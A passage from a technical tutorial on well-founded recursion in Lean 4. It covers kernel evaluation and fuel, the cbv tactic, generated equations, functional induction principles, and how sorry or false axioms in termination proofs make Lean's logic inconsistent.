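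In June 2026, another release changed how strictly Lean enforces reducibility marks in general. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.31.0* (2026) gives the example of a constant `x` defined as 5, which `rfl` can unfold but `simp` cannot, because `x` is only semireducible. The release highlights mention no change to fuel or opaque proofs. Functions that use well-founded recursion already had the strictest mark, so the stricter checks mostly affect proofs that had unfolded a definition despite its mark, as Limperg's `by rfl` did. The release notes usually recommend `@[reducible]` for a definition that should unfold, but for `ack` this annotation helps no more than `@[semireducible]`.

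### Should the kernel reduce proofs at all?

The developers disagreed about this direction. Breitner explained his reasons in April 2025, in the thread that Figueroa-Reid started. Reducing termination proofs often worked, but occasionally the kernel timed out with little indication of the cause. He concluded that people should use well-founded recursion only if they care that a function with the given equations exists, and never if they want those equations to hold by computation.

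His other reason was Lean's new module system, which lets a file import another without its proofs. If evaluating a function can require looking inside a proof, Lean can't leave the proof out. Sebastian Ullrich had made the same point to Limperg a year earlier. He thought Lean had to choose between reducing as many of these functions as possible and not importing proofs, and that large libraries would need to leave proofs out to keep memory, disk space and processing time under control. He also found it more surprising that these functions had ever reduced than that they were irreducible by default, because this was the only place where Lean had to reduce proofs.

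Limperg didn't dispute the technical argument. But Lean unfolds almost every other definition automatically, and new users know nothing about how proofs reduce, so these functions look like exceptions to them.

Mario Carneiro agreed with Breitner that proofs should be irrelevant to computation, but objected that this was no reason to make well-founded recursion worse. He said the change was turning it into "a big bugaboo" and discouraging people from using it. He thought it should never have been implemented by reducing proofs, and proposed making `WellFounded.fix` a kernel primitive with its own computation rule. Breitner worried that a rule that does not depend on the proof could make the kernel unfold a function forever. Carneiro suggested applying the rule only to terms without variables.

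If the general equation of `fix` held by computation, type checking would be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could tell in all cases whether two terms are definitionally equal. This is because under a false hypothesis, such as one assumed in a proof by contradiction, one may be able to "prove" that a relation with an infinite descending chain is well-founded. A function that recurses along that chain would unfold forever.

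In August 2025, Shastri showed that Lean's existing rules already allow such an equation. Shastri's operator `fix'` replaces the user's well-foundedness proof with one that never finishes reducing, so there is always another constructor to unfold, and the general equation holds by `rfl`. Albert Smith used the operator to define an integer square root, and `decide` proved that the square root of 10²⁰⁰ is 10¹⁰⁰. But an earlier version of the trick had made Lean loop forever when comparing the two sides of an equation for the base-2 logarithm. These results support both Carneiro's claim that evaluation doesn't need the user's proof and Breitner's worry about unlimited unfolding. The planned restriction on the recursor of `Acc` would presumably rule the trick out.

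Lean 4.27 is a compromise between the two positions. The kernel no longer reduces proofs, and it can evaluate terms without variables, as Carneiro wanted, but only for measures that are natural numbers. The main drawback of the current design therefore affects functions like `ack`, whose measure is not a natural number. Carneiro had asked why Breitner's proposal had this restriction, since recursion on a value of any inductive type could serve the same purpose. A return to reducing proofs looks unlikely, since the module system left its experimental phase in the same release.

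### When the function has to compute

For functions that appear in types, or anywhere else where definitional equality matters, The Lean Language Reference recommends structural recursion. Sometimes this takes only a small change, such as splitting the pair in `walk`. Functions with a lexicographic measure may need more. Pechersky (2025), in *structural recursion instead of well founded*, started a discussion in which Aaron Liu demonstrated a technique for merging two sorted lists. It splits the recursion into two structural ones and passes the outer function to the inner one as an argument. The same technique works for the Ackermann function:

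```lean
def ackS : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0     => fun y => y + 1
  | x + 1 => go (ackS x)
where
  go (k : Nat → Nat) : Nat → Nat
    | 0     => k 1
    | y + 1 => k (go k y)

example : ackS 2 3 = 9 := rfl
```

The outer function recurses on `x` and returns a function of `y`. The helper `go` receives the function for the previous `x` as `k` and recurses on `y`. The definition uses no measure or termination proof, and the equations of `ack` hold by `rfl`.

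Such rewriting can make a definition harder to read. Pechersky's thread was about Mathlib's `Nat.digits`, which lists the digits of a number. Mathlib's maintainers had given it a structurally recursive definition with fuel so that the kernel could evaluate it, and Pechersky found the result clunky. Bhavik Mehta said at the time that well-founded recursion can be more readable and sometimes easier to prove things about, while definitions with fuel compute better. Since Lean 4.27 this tradeoff matters less for functions with a number as their measure, because Lean adds the fuel itself and generates the same theorems as before.

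For other measures, we can still add fuel by hand and keep the original definition. Breitner suggested a neat way to do this in his reply to Hernández. Here it is in a slightly different form, with `div` as the example because its equation is short:

```lean
def iter {α : Type} (x : α) (step : α → α) : Nat → α
  | 0        => x
  | fuel + 1 => step (iter x step fuel)

theorem iter_eq {α : Type} {x : α} {step : α → α}
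    (h : x = step x) : ∀ fuel, x = iter x step fuel
  | 0        => rfl
  | fuel + 1 => h.trans (congrArg step (iter_eq h fuel))

def divIter : Nat → Nat → Nat :=
  iter div (fun self n k =>
    if k = 0 then 0
    else if n < k then 0
    else 1 + self (n - k) k) 1000000

theorem div_eq_divIter : div = divIter :=
  iter_eq div.eq_unfold _
```

`divIter` applies the body of `div` up to a million times, and calls the original `div` if this fuel runs out. Lean generates the theorem `div.eq_unfold`, which states that `div` equals its own body. So `div` equals `divIter` for any amount of fuel, and we don't have to prove that a million is enough. If it isn't, the two remain equal, but the kernel is left with a call to the original `div`. It can still evaluate that call on known numbers because the measure of `div` is a natural number, but it would get stuck on a function such as `ack`. To prove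 `div 7 2 = 3`, we can rewrite `div` to `divIter` and then use `decide`.

The compiled program should keep using `div`. Compiled code doesn't evaluate `iter` lazily as the kernel does, so it would work through all the fuel before starting the division. Junyan Xu ran into a related problem in October 2025 after rewriting a Mathlib function with fuel so that the kernel could evaluate it. A test that ran the compiled code on 2²⁰²⁴⁰ crashed, and Xu had to change how the compiler treated the function. The kernel has limits too, as Xu found when proving `Nat.log2 (2 ^ 20240) = 20240` by `rfl` overflowed the stack, while `#eval` computed the logarithm.

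For large computations, one can use `native_decide`, which compiles the decision procedure, runs it, and accepts the answer. Compiled code contains no termination proofs, so neither the irreducible mark nor an opaque proof blocks evaluation, and Breitner pointed out that it can be very efficient. But the kernel no longer checks the computation, so a compiler bug could let `native_decide` prove a false statement. It would also run forever on the function `down` from the previous section, whose compiled code never returns.

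Lean records this extra trust as an axiom, named `Lean.trustCompiler` in 2025. That year's release notes in the Lean Language Reference describe a bug that could leave the axiom out of the axiom list for a theorem proved this way.

None of these methods proves an equation for all `n`, except where structural recursion makes it hold by `rfl`. Rewriting with the function's equations is usually easier, both for general statements and for small calculations.

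## How are theorems about such a function proved?

A proof about `div` usually begins by rewriting with its defining equation. According to the *Well Founded Recursion* chapter of Lean's manual, the lack of definitional equality doesn't typically make such proofs harder. To prove a statement about all inputs, we usually also need induction, and Lean derives a suitable induction principle from the function.

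### The generated equations

The main equation for `div` is called `div.eq_def`:

```
div.eq_def : ∀ (n k : Nat),
  div n k =
    if k = 0 then 0
    else if n < k then 0
    else 1 + div (n - k) k
```

The theorem `div.eq_unfold`, which we used to prove that `div` equals `divIter`, states the same thing as an equation between functions. If a function is written with patterns, Lean also generates a numbered equation for each clause. The Ackermann function has three:

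```
ack.eq_1 : ∀ y, ack 0 y = y + 1
ack.eq_2 : ∀ x, ack (x + 1) 0 = ack x 1
ack.eq_3 : ∀ x y,
  ack (x + 1) (y + 1) = ack x (ack (x + 1) y)
```

`div` is defined without pattern matching, so its only numbered equation, `div.eq_1`, is the same as `div.eq_def`. Proofs from before June 2024 may use the older names `._eq_1` and `._unfold`. Lean's release notes for version 4.8 (2024) list the renaming as a breaking change.

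Three common tactics use these equations:

- `unfold div` rewrites with `div.eq_def` and goes only one level deep.
- `rw [div]` tries the numbered equations in order and rewrites with the first one that fits.
- `simp [div]` also uses the numbered equations, but keeps applying them until none fits.

If `x` and `y` are variables, `rw [ack]` fails on `ack x y` because none of the three patterns matches. `unfold ack` works but leaves a `match` expression in the goal, which the `split` tactic can then divide into cases.

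Here is a proof by rewriting that 7 divided by 2 is 3:

```lean
example : div 7 2 = 3 := by
  rw [div, div, div, div]
  simp
```

Each `div` in the list unfolds one more call, first for the argument 7, then for 5, 3 and 1. (Lean writes 5 as `7 - 2` here, and so on.) The goal now contains four nested copies of the function's body, and the innermost copy still has a call to `div` in its last branch. `simp` evaluates the tests, drops that branch because 1 is less than 2, and is left with 1 + (1 + (1 + 0)) = 3.

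### Why `simp` can loop

`simp [div]` alone also proves `div 7 2 = 3`. `simp` evaluates the condition of an `if` before it enters the branches, so with known numbers it stops where the program would stop.

When the arguments are variables, `simp` may keep unfolding the function. Suppose the goal contains `div n k` and we know nothing about `n` and `k`. `simp` uses the equation to replace the call with the body. It can't decide either test, so it enters the branches and reaches `div (n - k) k`. Unfolding that call produces `div (n - k - k) k`, and `simp` continues until it reaches a built-in limit and reports an error. *Functional induction*, a 2024 post on the Lean project's blog, warns about this problem.

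`simp` loops despite the termination proof. The proof shows that the recursion ends for every particular `n`, but `simp` is unfolding a call in which `n` has no specific value.

The simplest remedy is to unfold `div` once with `rw` or `unfold` and then call `simp` without mentioning `div`. Another is to prove a version of the equation with conditions:

```lean
theorem div_step {n k : Nat}
    (h₁ : ¬k = 0) (h₂ : ¬n < k) :
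    div n k = 1 + div (n - k) k := by
  rw [div, if_neg h₁, if_neg h₂]
```

`simp [div_step]` rewrites a call only if it can prove both conditions. For the new call it would have to prove `¬n - k < k`, which normally doesn't follow from the hypotheses, so `simp` stops.

`simp` is less likely to loop on functions defined by pattern matching, because each equation applies only when the arguments match its pattern. For example, `simp [ack]` turns `ack (x + 1) (y + 1)` into `ack x (ack (x + 1) y)` and stops there, because no equation matches either of the resulting calls while `x` and `y` are variables. Lean also has a linter for looping, `loopingSimpArgs`.

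### Evaluation with `cbv`

Counting how many times to write `div` in a `rw` soon becomes tedious. The tactic `cbv` (call-by-value) does this kind of evaluation automatically. Lean 4.29 introduced it, and the release notes for 4.30 (2026) no longer describe it as experimental.

```lean
example : div 7 2 = 3 := by cbv
example : ack 2 3 = 9 := by cbv
```

The second example matters more, because `rfl` and `decide` can't prove it. `cbv` can, because it doesn't rely on the kernel to evaluate anything. According to Lean's *Cbv Evaluator*, the documentation of the tactic's source code, `cbv` unfolds a function call by first trying any rewrite rules that users have registered with the attribute `cbv_eval`, then the numbered equations, and then the unfolding equation. Like `simp`, it reduces `if` and `match` before it evaluates the branches, so it never unfolds a recursive call in a branch that the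 program wouldn't take.

Each `cbv` step produces a proof, which the kernel checks like any other. In *Experimental `cbv` and `cbv_decide` tactic in nightly*, Różowski (2026) notes that `cbv`, unlike `native_decide`, needs no extra axiom and no trust in the compiler. The proof still depends on the axioms used to prove the function's equations, including `sorryAx` if someone skipped the termination proof.

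`cbv` can also help with functions that the kernel can evaluate in principle. Różowski's example is a structurally recursive function for the Fibonacci numbers. `rfl` proves that the 10th number is 55 but fails to prove that the 200th is divisible by 3, while `cbv` proves both. Computing the 200th number would take more than 10⁴¹ calls if each recursive call were evaluated separately, so `cbv` must be reusing results. According to its documentation, it shares common subterms.

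A companion tactic, `decide_cbv`, evaluates decision procedures in the same way. It was a response to a user who couldn't use `decide` to prove that 15 is not a power of a prime. `decide_cbv` proves this for both 15 and 111111111111111155.

The documentation calls `cbv` a best-effort tactic. It doesn't evaluate anything inside a function expression or a "for all" statement. It may also leave an argument unchanged if the result's type depends on it, because replacing the argument with an equal one would change that type. By default it stops after 100,000 steps, and since version 4.30 users can change this limit with `set_option cbv.maxSteps`.

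### A proof by strong induction

Neither `cbv` nor a fixed number of rewrites can prove a statement about `div n k` for all `n`, such as `div n k * k ≤ n`.

Ordinary induction doesn't fit well here. It would let us assume the statement for `n - 1`, but `div n k` calls itself on `n - k`. Strong induction lets us assume the statement for every number smaller than `n`:

```lean
theorem div_mul_le (n k : Nat) : div n k * k ≤ n := by
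  induction n using Nat.strongRecOn with
  | ind n ih =>
    rw [div]
    split
    · omega
    · split
      · omega
      · have h := ih (n - k) (by omega)
        rw [Nat.add_mul]
        omega
```

After we unfold `div`, each `split` divides the proof according to one of the function's two tests. In the first two branches `div` returns 0, and the goal is `0 * k ≤ n`. In the last branch the goal is

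(1 + div (n − k) k) · k ≤ n.

The hypothesis `ih` applies only to numbers below `n`, so using it for `n - k` requires a proof that `n - k < n`. Applying it gives `h`, the inequality div (n − k) k · k ≤ n − k. `Nat.add_mul` multiplies out the left-hand side of the goal, giving k + div (n − k) k · k. By `h`, this is at most k + (n − k), which equals `n` because `k` is at most `n` in this branch.

Much of this proof repeats the definition of `div`. We had to split the cases the same way and find the recursive call, and the inner `by omega` proves the termination obligation again.

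For `div` the repetition costs little, but with other functions it can be worse. Lean's blog post gives the example of a function that takes elements alternately from two lists:

```lean
def alternate {α : Type} : List α → List α → List α
  | [],      ys => ys
  | x :: xs, ys => x :: alternate ys xs
termination_by xs ys => xs.length + ys.length
```

The lists swap places at each call, so only the sum of their lengths decreases every time. The post proves that the result is as long as the two lists together, using a theorem that calls itself on `ys` and `xs`. This theorem needs the same `termination_by` clause as the function, and so would every further theorem proved this way.

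### The functional induction principle

Since version 4.8, Lean has derived a functional induction principle from each recursive function. Here is the one for `div`:

```
div.induct (k : Nat) (motive : Nat → Prop)
  (case1 : ∀ n, k = 0 → motive n)
  (case2 : ∀ n, ¬k = 0 → n < k → motive n)
  (case3 : ∀ n, ¬k = 0 → ¬n < k →
    motive (n - k) → motive n)
  (n : Nat) : motive n
```

The `motive` is the property we want to prove for every `n`. The principle has one case for each branch of the function, and in each case we can assume the results of the tests that lead to that branch. The last branch contains a recursive call on `n - k`, so in `case3` we can also assume the property for `n - k`, without having to prove that `n - k` is smaller than `n`.

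That proof is already inside the principle. Lean's documentation of the module that generates these principles describes how it adapts the function's internal definition to return proofs. Written by hand, in the style of `divFix`, the result for `div` would look like this:

```lean
theorem divInduct (k : Nat) (motive : Nat → Prop)
    (case1 : ∀ n, k = 0 → motive n)
    (case2 : ∀ n, ¬k = 0 → n < k → motive n)
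    (case3 : ∀ n, ¬k = 0 → ¬n < k →
      motive (n - k) → motive n)
    (n : Nat) : motive n :=
  Nat.lt_wfRel.wf.fix
    (fun m ih =>
      if h₁ : k = 0 then case1 m h₁
      else if h₂ : m < k then case2 m h₁ h₂
      else case3 m h₁ h₂
        (ih (m - k) (by show m - k < m; omega)))
    n
```

This term calls `ih` to get a proof of the motive for `m - k`, just as `divFix` calls `self` to get the quotient for `m - k`. When Lean generates the principle, it takes the termination proof from the function's definition.

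With the tactic `fun_induction`, the theorem about `div` becomes shorter:

```lean
theorem div_mul_le' (n k : Nat) :
    div n k * k ≤ n := by
  fun_induction div n k with
  | case1 => omega
  | case2 => omega
  | case3 =>
    rw [Nat.add_mul]
    omega
```

The tactic also unfolds `div` in each case, so the goals are the same as before. We no longer have to choose an induction principle, split the cases or prove `n - k < n`, so only the arithmetic remains. If the goal contains just one suitable call to `div`, we can leave out the arguments and write `fun_induction div`.

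To show that the quotient isn't too small either, we can prove an upper bound on `n`. This time the divisor must be positive:

```lean
theorem lt_div_mul (n k : Nat) (hk : 0 < k) :
    n < (div n k + 1) * k := by
  fun_induction div n k with
  | case1 => omega
  | case2 => omega
  | case3 =>
    simp only [Nat.add_mul] at *
    omega
```

In `case1` the hypothesis `k = 0` contradicts `hk`. Together, the two theorems determine `div n k` for every positive `k`, since only one multiple of `k` is at most `n` and within `k` of it.

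### Ackermann's function

When Breitner (2024), in *Induction principles from recursion*, looked for people to test a prototype, he used the Ackermann function as his example. With the variable names of the definition above, its principle is:

```
ack.induct (motive : Nat → Nat → Prop)
  (case1 : ∀ y, motive 0 y)
  (case2 : ∀ x, motive x 1 → motive (x + 1) 0)
  (case3 : ∀ x y,
    motive (x + 1) y →
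    motive x (ack (x + 1) y) →
    motive (x + 1) (y + 1))
  (x y : Nat) : motive x y
```

The last clause of `ack` contains two recursive calls, one inside the other, so `case3` has two induction hypotheses. The hypothesis for the outer call is about `x` and `ack (x + 1) y`, and we can use it without knowing anything about the size of `ack (x + 1) y`.

For example, `ack x y` is always greater than `y`:

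```lean
theorem lt_ack (x y : Nat) : y < ack x y := by
  fun_induction ack x y <;> omega
```

The symbol `<;>` runs `omega` on all three cases. In the first, the goal is `y < y + 1`. In the second, the goal is `0 < ack x 1`, and the hypothesis is `1 < ack x 1`. In the third, write r for `ack (x + 1) y`. The hypotheses y < r and r < ack x r together imply the goal, y + 1 < ack x r. A proof without the functional induction principle would need a nested induction on `x` and `y`, or a recursive theorem with its own termination measure.

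Breitner noted that other proof assistants, such as Isabelle, already had this feature. He reported that it made proofs notably shorter and simpler in Cedar, a larger project.

### What counts as a branch

Lean creates cases only for an `if` or `match` that determines the function's whole result. In `1 + (if c then a else b)`, the `if` determines only part of the result, so Lean puts both branches in the same case, and we have to split them ourselves.

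A recursive call inside `map` produces a more general hypothesis. For `Tree.map`, the case is essentially

```
∀ v ts, (∀ t, t ∈ ts → motive t) →
  motive (.node v ts)
```

We may assume the property for every subtree `t` in the list `ts`. Lean's preprocessing added the condition `t ∈ ts` for the termination proof.

The induction principle for `div` doesn't depend on what `div` returns. In *New Lean blog post*, a thread Christiansen (2024) started, Wojciech Nawrocki wrote a variant of `alternate` that returns its elements in reverse order, and observed that both functions have the same induction principle. Breitner replied that he had sometimes defined a function just to get its induction principle, or used one function's principle in a proof about something else. Nested calls are an exception because a hypothesis then mentions the function's own value, as in `ack.induct`.

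### Fixed parameters

The motive of `div.induct` takes only `n`, because `k` is a fixed parameter, which every recursive call passes on unchanged. The hypothesis `0 < k` in the second theorem was therefore available in every case, and the induction hypothesis didn't repeat it as a condition.

Before version 4.19, Lean recognized fixed parameters only if they came before the ones that vary. In `div` the varying `n` comes first, so `k` would have been part of the motive, and `case3` would have assumed `motive (n - k) k`. The Lean Language Reference illustrates the change with a function that appends the list `bs` to the list `as`:

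```lean
def app {α : Type} (as bs : List α) : List α :=
  match as with
  | []      => bs
  | a :: as => a :: app as bs
```

The old principle had a motive with two arguments, `as` and `bs`. The new one doesn't include `bs` at all, because no test depends on it. But if we write the function so that both lists go through the pattern match, as in `| a :: as, bs => a :: app as bs`, Lean doesn't treat `bs` as fixed.

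The change broke some proofs that used the principle by name. With the ordinary `induction` tactic, one has to write `induction n using div.induct k`, which requires knowing that `k` is fixed and `n` isn't. In the blog post that Christiansen announced, fixed parameters still had to be supplied this way. The `fun_induction` tactic, added a year later in Lean 4.18, determines which parameters are fixed automatically. The Lean 4.18 release notes (2025) describe it as a convenience on top of `induction`, but it also protects proofs against changes like the one in 4.19.

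### Overlapping patterns

The next function adds two lists element by element and stops at the end of the shorter one:

```lean
def zipAdd : List Nat → List Nat → List Nat
  | x :: xs, y :: ys => (x + y) :: zipAdd xs ys
  | _,       _       => []
```

The pattern in the second clause would match any two lists, but Lean uses that clause only if the first one doesn't apply. The induction principle has to express this, so its second case comes with an extra hypothesis:

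```
case2 : ∀ xs ys,
  (∀ x xs' y ys',
    xs = x :: xs' → ys = y :: ys' → False) →
  motive xs ys
```

In words, at least one of the two lists is empty. The function's second numbered equation has the same condition, so we have to prove that condition when we rewrite with the equation.

If we divided the cases by hand, according to whether each list is empty, we would get four cases, three of which belong to the second clause. The functional induction principle has only two. The difference grows with the data type. For two arguments of a type with ten constructors there are 100 combinations, even if the function treats 99 of them alike. (`zipAdd` is structurally recursive, but Lean generates the same kind of principle for such functions.)

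### Mutual functions

If two functions call each other, we usually have to prove a property of each at the same time, so the principle has two motives. For the functions `f` and `g` from the section on termination obligations, where `f (n + 1)` is `g n` and `g n` is `f n + 1`, it is essentially

```
f.mutual_induct (motive1 motive2 : Nat → Prop)
  (case1 : motive1 0)
  (case2 : ∀ n, motive2 n → motive1 (n + 1))
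  (case3 : ∀ n, motive1 n → motive2 n) :
  (∀ n, motive1 n) ∧ (∀ n, motive2 n)
```

We can use it to prove that `f n` is `n` and `g n` is `n + 1`. In `case2`, `f (n + 1)` is `g n`, which is `n + 1` by the hypothesis about `g`. In `case3`, `g n` is `f n + 1`, which is `n + 1` by the hypothesis about `f`. Lean also generates `f.induct` and `g.induct`, which have the same cases, but each has a conclusion about only one of the functions.

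When `fun_induction` arrived, it didn't support mutually recursive functions. For those, one can apply `f.mutual_induct` like any other theorem and state both motives explicitly.

### Cases without induction, and goals that unfold

Some facts about a recursive function need its case distinctions but no induction hypothesis. For these, Lean generates a second principle, `div.fun_cases`, which has the same three cases as `div.induct` but leaves out `motive (n - k)`. The matching tactic, `fun_cases`, arrived together with `fun_induction` in version 4.18. Here it shows that the quotient is 0 if `n` is smaller than `k`:

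```lean
theorem div_small (n k : Nat) (h : n < k) :
    div n k = 0 := by
  fun_cases div n k <;> omega
```

The first two cases have the goal `0 = 0`, and in the third the hypotheses `n < k` and `¬n < k` contradict each other.

These goals no longer contain `div n k` because the tactics use a newer variant of the principles. The original `div.induct` divides the proof into cases but leaves `div n k` in the goal, so the user has to rewrite it in every case and risks a `simp` loop. Lean's release notes for version 4.20 (2025) introduced principles that unfold the function as well. For `div`, the induction principle of this kind is:

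```
div.induct_unfolding (k : Nat)
  (motive : Nat → Nat → Prop)
  (case1 : ∀ n, k = 0 → motive n 0)
  (case2 : ∀ n, ¬k = 0 → n < k → motive n 0)
  (case3 : ∀ n, ¬k = 0 → ¬n < k →
    motive (n - k) (div (n - k) k) →
    motive n (1 + div (n - k) k))
  (n : Nat) : motive n (div n k)
```

The motive now has a second argument for the function's result, and each case contains the value that its branch returns. According to the release notes, this should be more reliable and more efficient than splitting the cases and then rewriting. The corresponding `div.fun_cases_unfolding` omits the induction hypothesis.

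Lean can also suggest such proofs through the tactic `try?`, which searches for a proof and, since version 4.18, can suggest ones that use `fun_induction`. The release notes give the example of proving that appending lists is associative. There, `try?` suggests induction along the function `app`, followed by the general-purpose tactic `grind` in each case.

The motive must be a proposition in the principles that Lean's module documentation describes, as it was in Breitner's prototype. In 2024 Eric Wieser asked whether it could also be a type of data, so that one could define a new function along the recursion of an old one. His example, which he called contrived, was a function whose result is a number below `ack m n`. Breitner thought this was very likely possible, but didn't know whether such functions would compute usefully, and asked for a concrete application, which Wieser didn't have.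 To define such a function, one therefore has to write out the recursion again, and Lean has to prove again that it terminates.

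## What does a theorem establish when the termination proof is sorry or an axiom?

What the theorem establishes depends mainly on whether the recursion terminates. If it does, someone can still supply the missing proof, and the theorem will hold. If it doesn't, the theorem establishes nothing, because Lean would also accept a proof of its negation. Recursive division without a check for a zero divisor is an example of this second case.

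### Division without the zero test

```lean
def badDiv (n k : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n < k then 0
  else 1 + badDiv (n - k) k
termination_by n
decreasing_by sorry
```

As we saw earlier, the obligation `n - k < n` is now false for `k = 0`. Lean accepts the definition anyway, with the warning that it uses `sorry`, and generates the usual lemmas. The defining equation leads to the contradiction from the first section, which takes two short steps in Lean:

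```lean
theorem badDiv_step (n : Nat) :
    badDiv n 0 = 1 + badDiv n 0 := by
  have h := badDiv.eq_def n 0
  rw [if_neg (Nat.not_lt_zero n), Nat.sub_zero] at h
  exact h

theorem badDiv_false : False := by
  have h := badDiv_step 0
  omega
```

The `rw` line removes the test, since no `n` is less than 0, and replaces `n - 0` with `n`. Then `omega` finds the contradiction. Other theorem provers must also prevent this derivation. Imandra's *Proving Program Termination* uses the equation f x = f x + 1 to explain why Imandra rejects such a function.

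Once we have `False`, we can prove any specification we like:

```lean
theorem badDiv_exact (n k : Nat) : badDiv n k * k = n :=
  badDiv_false.elim

theorem badDiv_hundred : badDiv 7 2 = 100 :=
  badDiv_false.elim
```

According to the first theorem, division never leaves a remainder. The second is about dividing by 2, where the function works. We can also prove `badDiv 7 2 = 3` by rewriting with the equation, as we did for `div`.

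`sorry` can prove `False` directly, but the contradiction is harder to notice when it comes through `badDiv`. `badDiv_false` doesn't contain the word `sorry`, and Lean attaches its warning to `badDiv`, which may be in another file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out that the editor shows its usual check marks next to a theorem even if something it depends on uses `sorry`. Someone who only meant to postpone a termination proof has made a contradiction available to every later proof, including those that a tactic finds automatically.

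The fuel construction from Lean 4.27 shows where the falsehood enters. To divide 7 by 0, it starts with 8 units of fuel and the true statement 7 < 8. Each call uses one unit but leaves the number at 7, so the next call needs a proof of 7 < 7, then of 7 < 6, and eventually of 7 < 0. A real termination proof would have to justify the first of these steps, but here `sorry` takes its place. In the logic, `badDiv 7 0` is therefore 8 plus a number derived from the supposed proof of 7 < 0.

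### What the program does with a zero divisor

None of this affects the compiled program. Given 7 and 0, it keeps calling itself with 7 and 0. Each call waits to add 1 to the result of the next, so the stack fills up and the program crashes. Given 7 and 2, it returns 3.

Endless recursion with no pending work can behave more strangely. In *Unreachable code in #eval from infinite loop*, Murrills (2025) tried a `partial` function that only calls itself with the same argument. `#eval` hung in a file without imports but reported "unreachable code" once the file imported a library.

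For `badDiv`, `#eval` doesn't get that far. It refuses even `badDiv 7 2`, because the function depends on `sorry`. The Lean Language Reference's *Interacting with Lean* explains that compiled code may rely on facts that proofs are supposed to guarantee, such as an array index being within bounds, and that running it without those guarantees can crash Lean itself. `badDiv` has no arrays, but its contradiction can do damage elsewhere:

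```lean
def peek (xs : Array Nat) : Nat :=
  xs[1000]'(badDiv_false.elim)
```

The term after the apostrophe is a proof that the array has more than 1000 elements. Given this proof, the compiled code skips the bounds check, so on a short array it would read whatever is in memory after the last element. `#eval` rejects `peek` too, because it checks for indirect uses of `sorry`, but `#eval!` skips that check. With `#eval!`, `badDiv 7 2` prints 3 and `badDiv 7 0` overflows the stack.

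### The same claim as an axiom

We can also write down the missing fact as an axiom and cite it in the termination proof:

```lean
axiom sub_smaller (n k : Nat) : ¬n < k → n - k < n

def badDivAx (n k : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n < k then 0
  else 1 + badDivAx (n - k) k
termination_by n
decreasing_by
  apply sub_smaller
  assumption
```

This time Lean gives no warning about `sorry`, because the file doesn't contain one. `#eval badDivAx 7 2` prints 3. According to the Lean Language Reference, axioms that occur only in proofs don't prevent Lean from generating code, and the documentation in Lean's source code mentions only `sorryAx` as a reason to abort evaluation. `#eval badDivAx 7 0` will therefore crash, and a version of `peek` built on this axiom would run without the safeguard.

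In the logic, the axiom is even more direct than `badDiv`. It contradicts arithmetic before we define any function:

```lean
theorem zero_lt_zero : 0 < 0 :=
  sub_smaller 0 0 (Nat.lt_irrefl 0)
```

`Nat.lt_irrefl 0` proves that 0 is not less than 0, which is the axiom's hypothesis. The axiom then gives `0 - 0 < 0`, which reduces to `0 < 0`.

A named axiom does have one advantage over `sorry` in that we can look up what it claims. A theorem that depends on `sub_smaller` is valid relative to that claim, whereas a dependency on `sorryAx` shows only that something is missing. The Lean Language Reference describes axioms as a way to try out the consequences of an idea before spending time on its proof, and a visible statement is better for that purpose than a placeholder.

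But the programmer has to state the axiom correctly, and it is easy to omit a hypothesis that was available in the original obligation. The Lean textbook chapter *More Inequalities* has an example. Merge sort splits a list into two halves and sorts each, so the termination proof must show that the halves are shorter than the list. A lemma claiming this for all lists is false, because splitting the empty list produces two empty lists, and 0 is not less than 0. The original obligation is true because merge sort only splits lists with at least two elements, and Lean puts that fact in the context. Closing the obligation with `sorry` would therefore assume something true, but declaring the general lemma as an axiom would make Lean's logic inconsistent.

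### Harmless equations and harmful induction

`badDiv` has an impossible defining equation. Other functions loop just as badly but have equations that nobody could object to:

```lean
def loop (x : Nat) : Nat := loop (x + 1)
termination_by x
decreasing_by sorry
```

The obligation `x + 1 < x` is false for every `x`, but the defining equation, `loop x = loop (x + 1)`, requires only that `loop` have the same value everywhere. A function that always returns 0 satisfies this equation, so the equation alone cannot lead to a contradiction. The looping function `fooInst`, which The Lean Language Reference completes with `sorry`, is even more harmless because it returns a `Unit`. That type has only one value, so any equation between the function's results is true.

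Lean accepts `loop` without `sorry` if we replace the last two lines with `partial_fixpoint`, which only requires that some function satisfy the equation. The manual gives a more useful example, a function that searches for the first number with a given property. If no number has the property, the equation does not determine the result, which according to the manual could be 42 or anything else.

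The danger in our version of `loop` is its functional induction principle:

```
loop.induct (motive : Nat → Prop)
  (case1 : ∀ x, motive (x + 1) → motive x)
  (x : Nat) : motive x
```

The principle has no base case. If we choose a property that no number has, `case1` only asks us to derive `False` from `False`:

```lean
theorem loop_false : False :=
  loop.induct (fun _ => False) (fun _ h => h) 0
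```

Nobody would write this by accident. The next proof looks more innocent:

```lean
theorem loop_seven (x : Nat) : loop x = 7 := by
  fun_induction loop x with
  | case1 x ih => exact ih
```

After unfolding, the goal is `loop (x + 1) = 7`, which is the induction hypothesis. The proof has the same form as the correct ones about `div` and `ack`, and it would also work with 8 in place of 7, although `loop` never returns either number at runtime.

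The induction principle is valid exactly when the calls can't go on forever. To make this precise, let R y x mean that the function, when applied to x, calls itself on y. Ignoring nested calls, the functional induction principle amounts to this: if P holds of x whenever it holds of every y with R y x, then P holds of every x. We already know that this is valid if R is well-founded, since Lean proves the principle by recursion along the relation. For the converse, we can choose "x is accessible" as the property P:

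```lean
theorem wf_of_induction {α : Type} (R : α → α → Prop)
    (ind : ∀ P : α → Prop,
      (∀ x, (∀ y, R y x → P y) → P x) → ∀ x, P x) :
    WellFounded R :=
  ⟨ind (Acc R) Acc.intro⟩
```

The induction step now requires that x be accessible if every y below it is, which the constructor `Acc.intro` provides. By the induction principle, every x is then accessible, so R is well-founded. Anyone who uses functional induction has therefore assumed termination, even if they don't mention it in the proof.

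For `loop`, R y x means y = x + 1, and the chain 0, 1, 2, … never ends. For `badDiv` with divisor 0, the call on each n makes a recursive call on the same n, so the induction step is "if P holds of n, then P holds of n", and we can prove `False` from the induction principle here too. A contradictory equation always comes with an invalid induction principle, because if the principle were valid, R would be well-founded and `WellFounded.fix` would give us a function that satisfies the equation. An invalid principle can also come with a consistent equation, as `loop` shows.

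With `partial_fixpoint` we can still reason by something like induction, but the conclusion is weaker. Suppose `loop` returned an `Option Nat`, with `none` meaning "no result". Lean would then generate a partial correctness theorem for proving that a property holds of x and r whenever `loop x` is `some r`. If we choose an impossible property again, we can conclude that `loop x` is never `some r`, which is true because the function never returns.

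### True obligations without a proof

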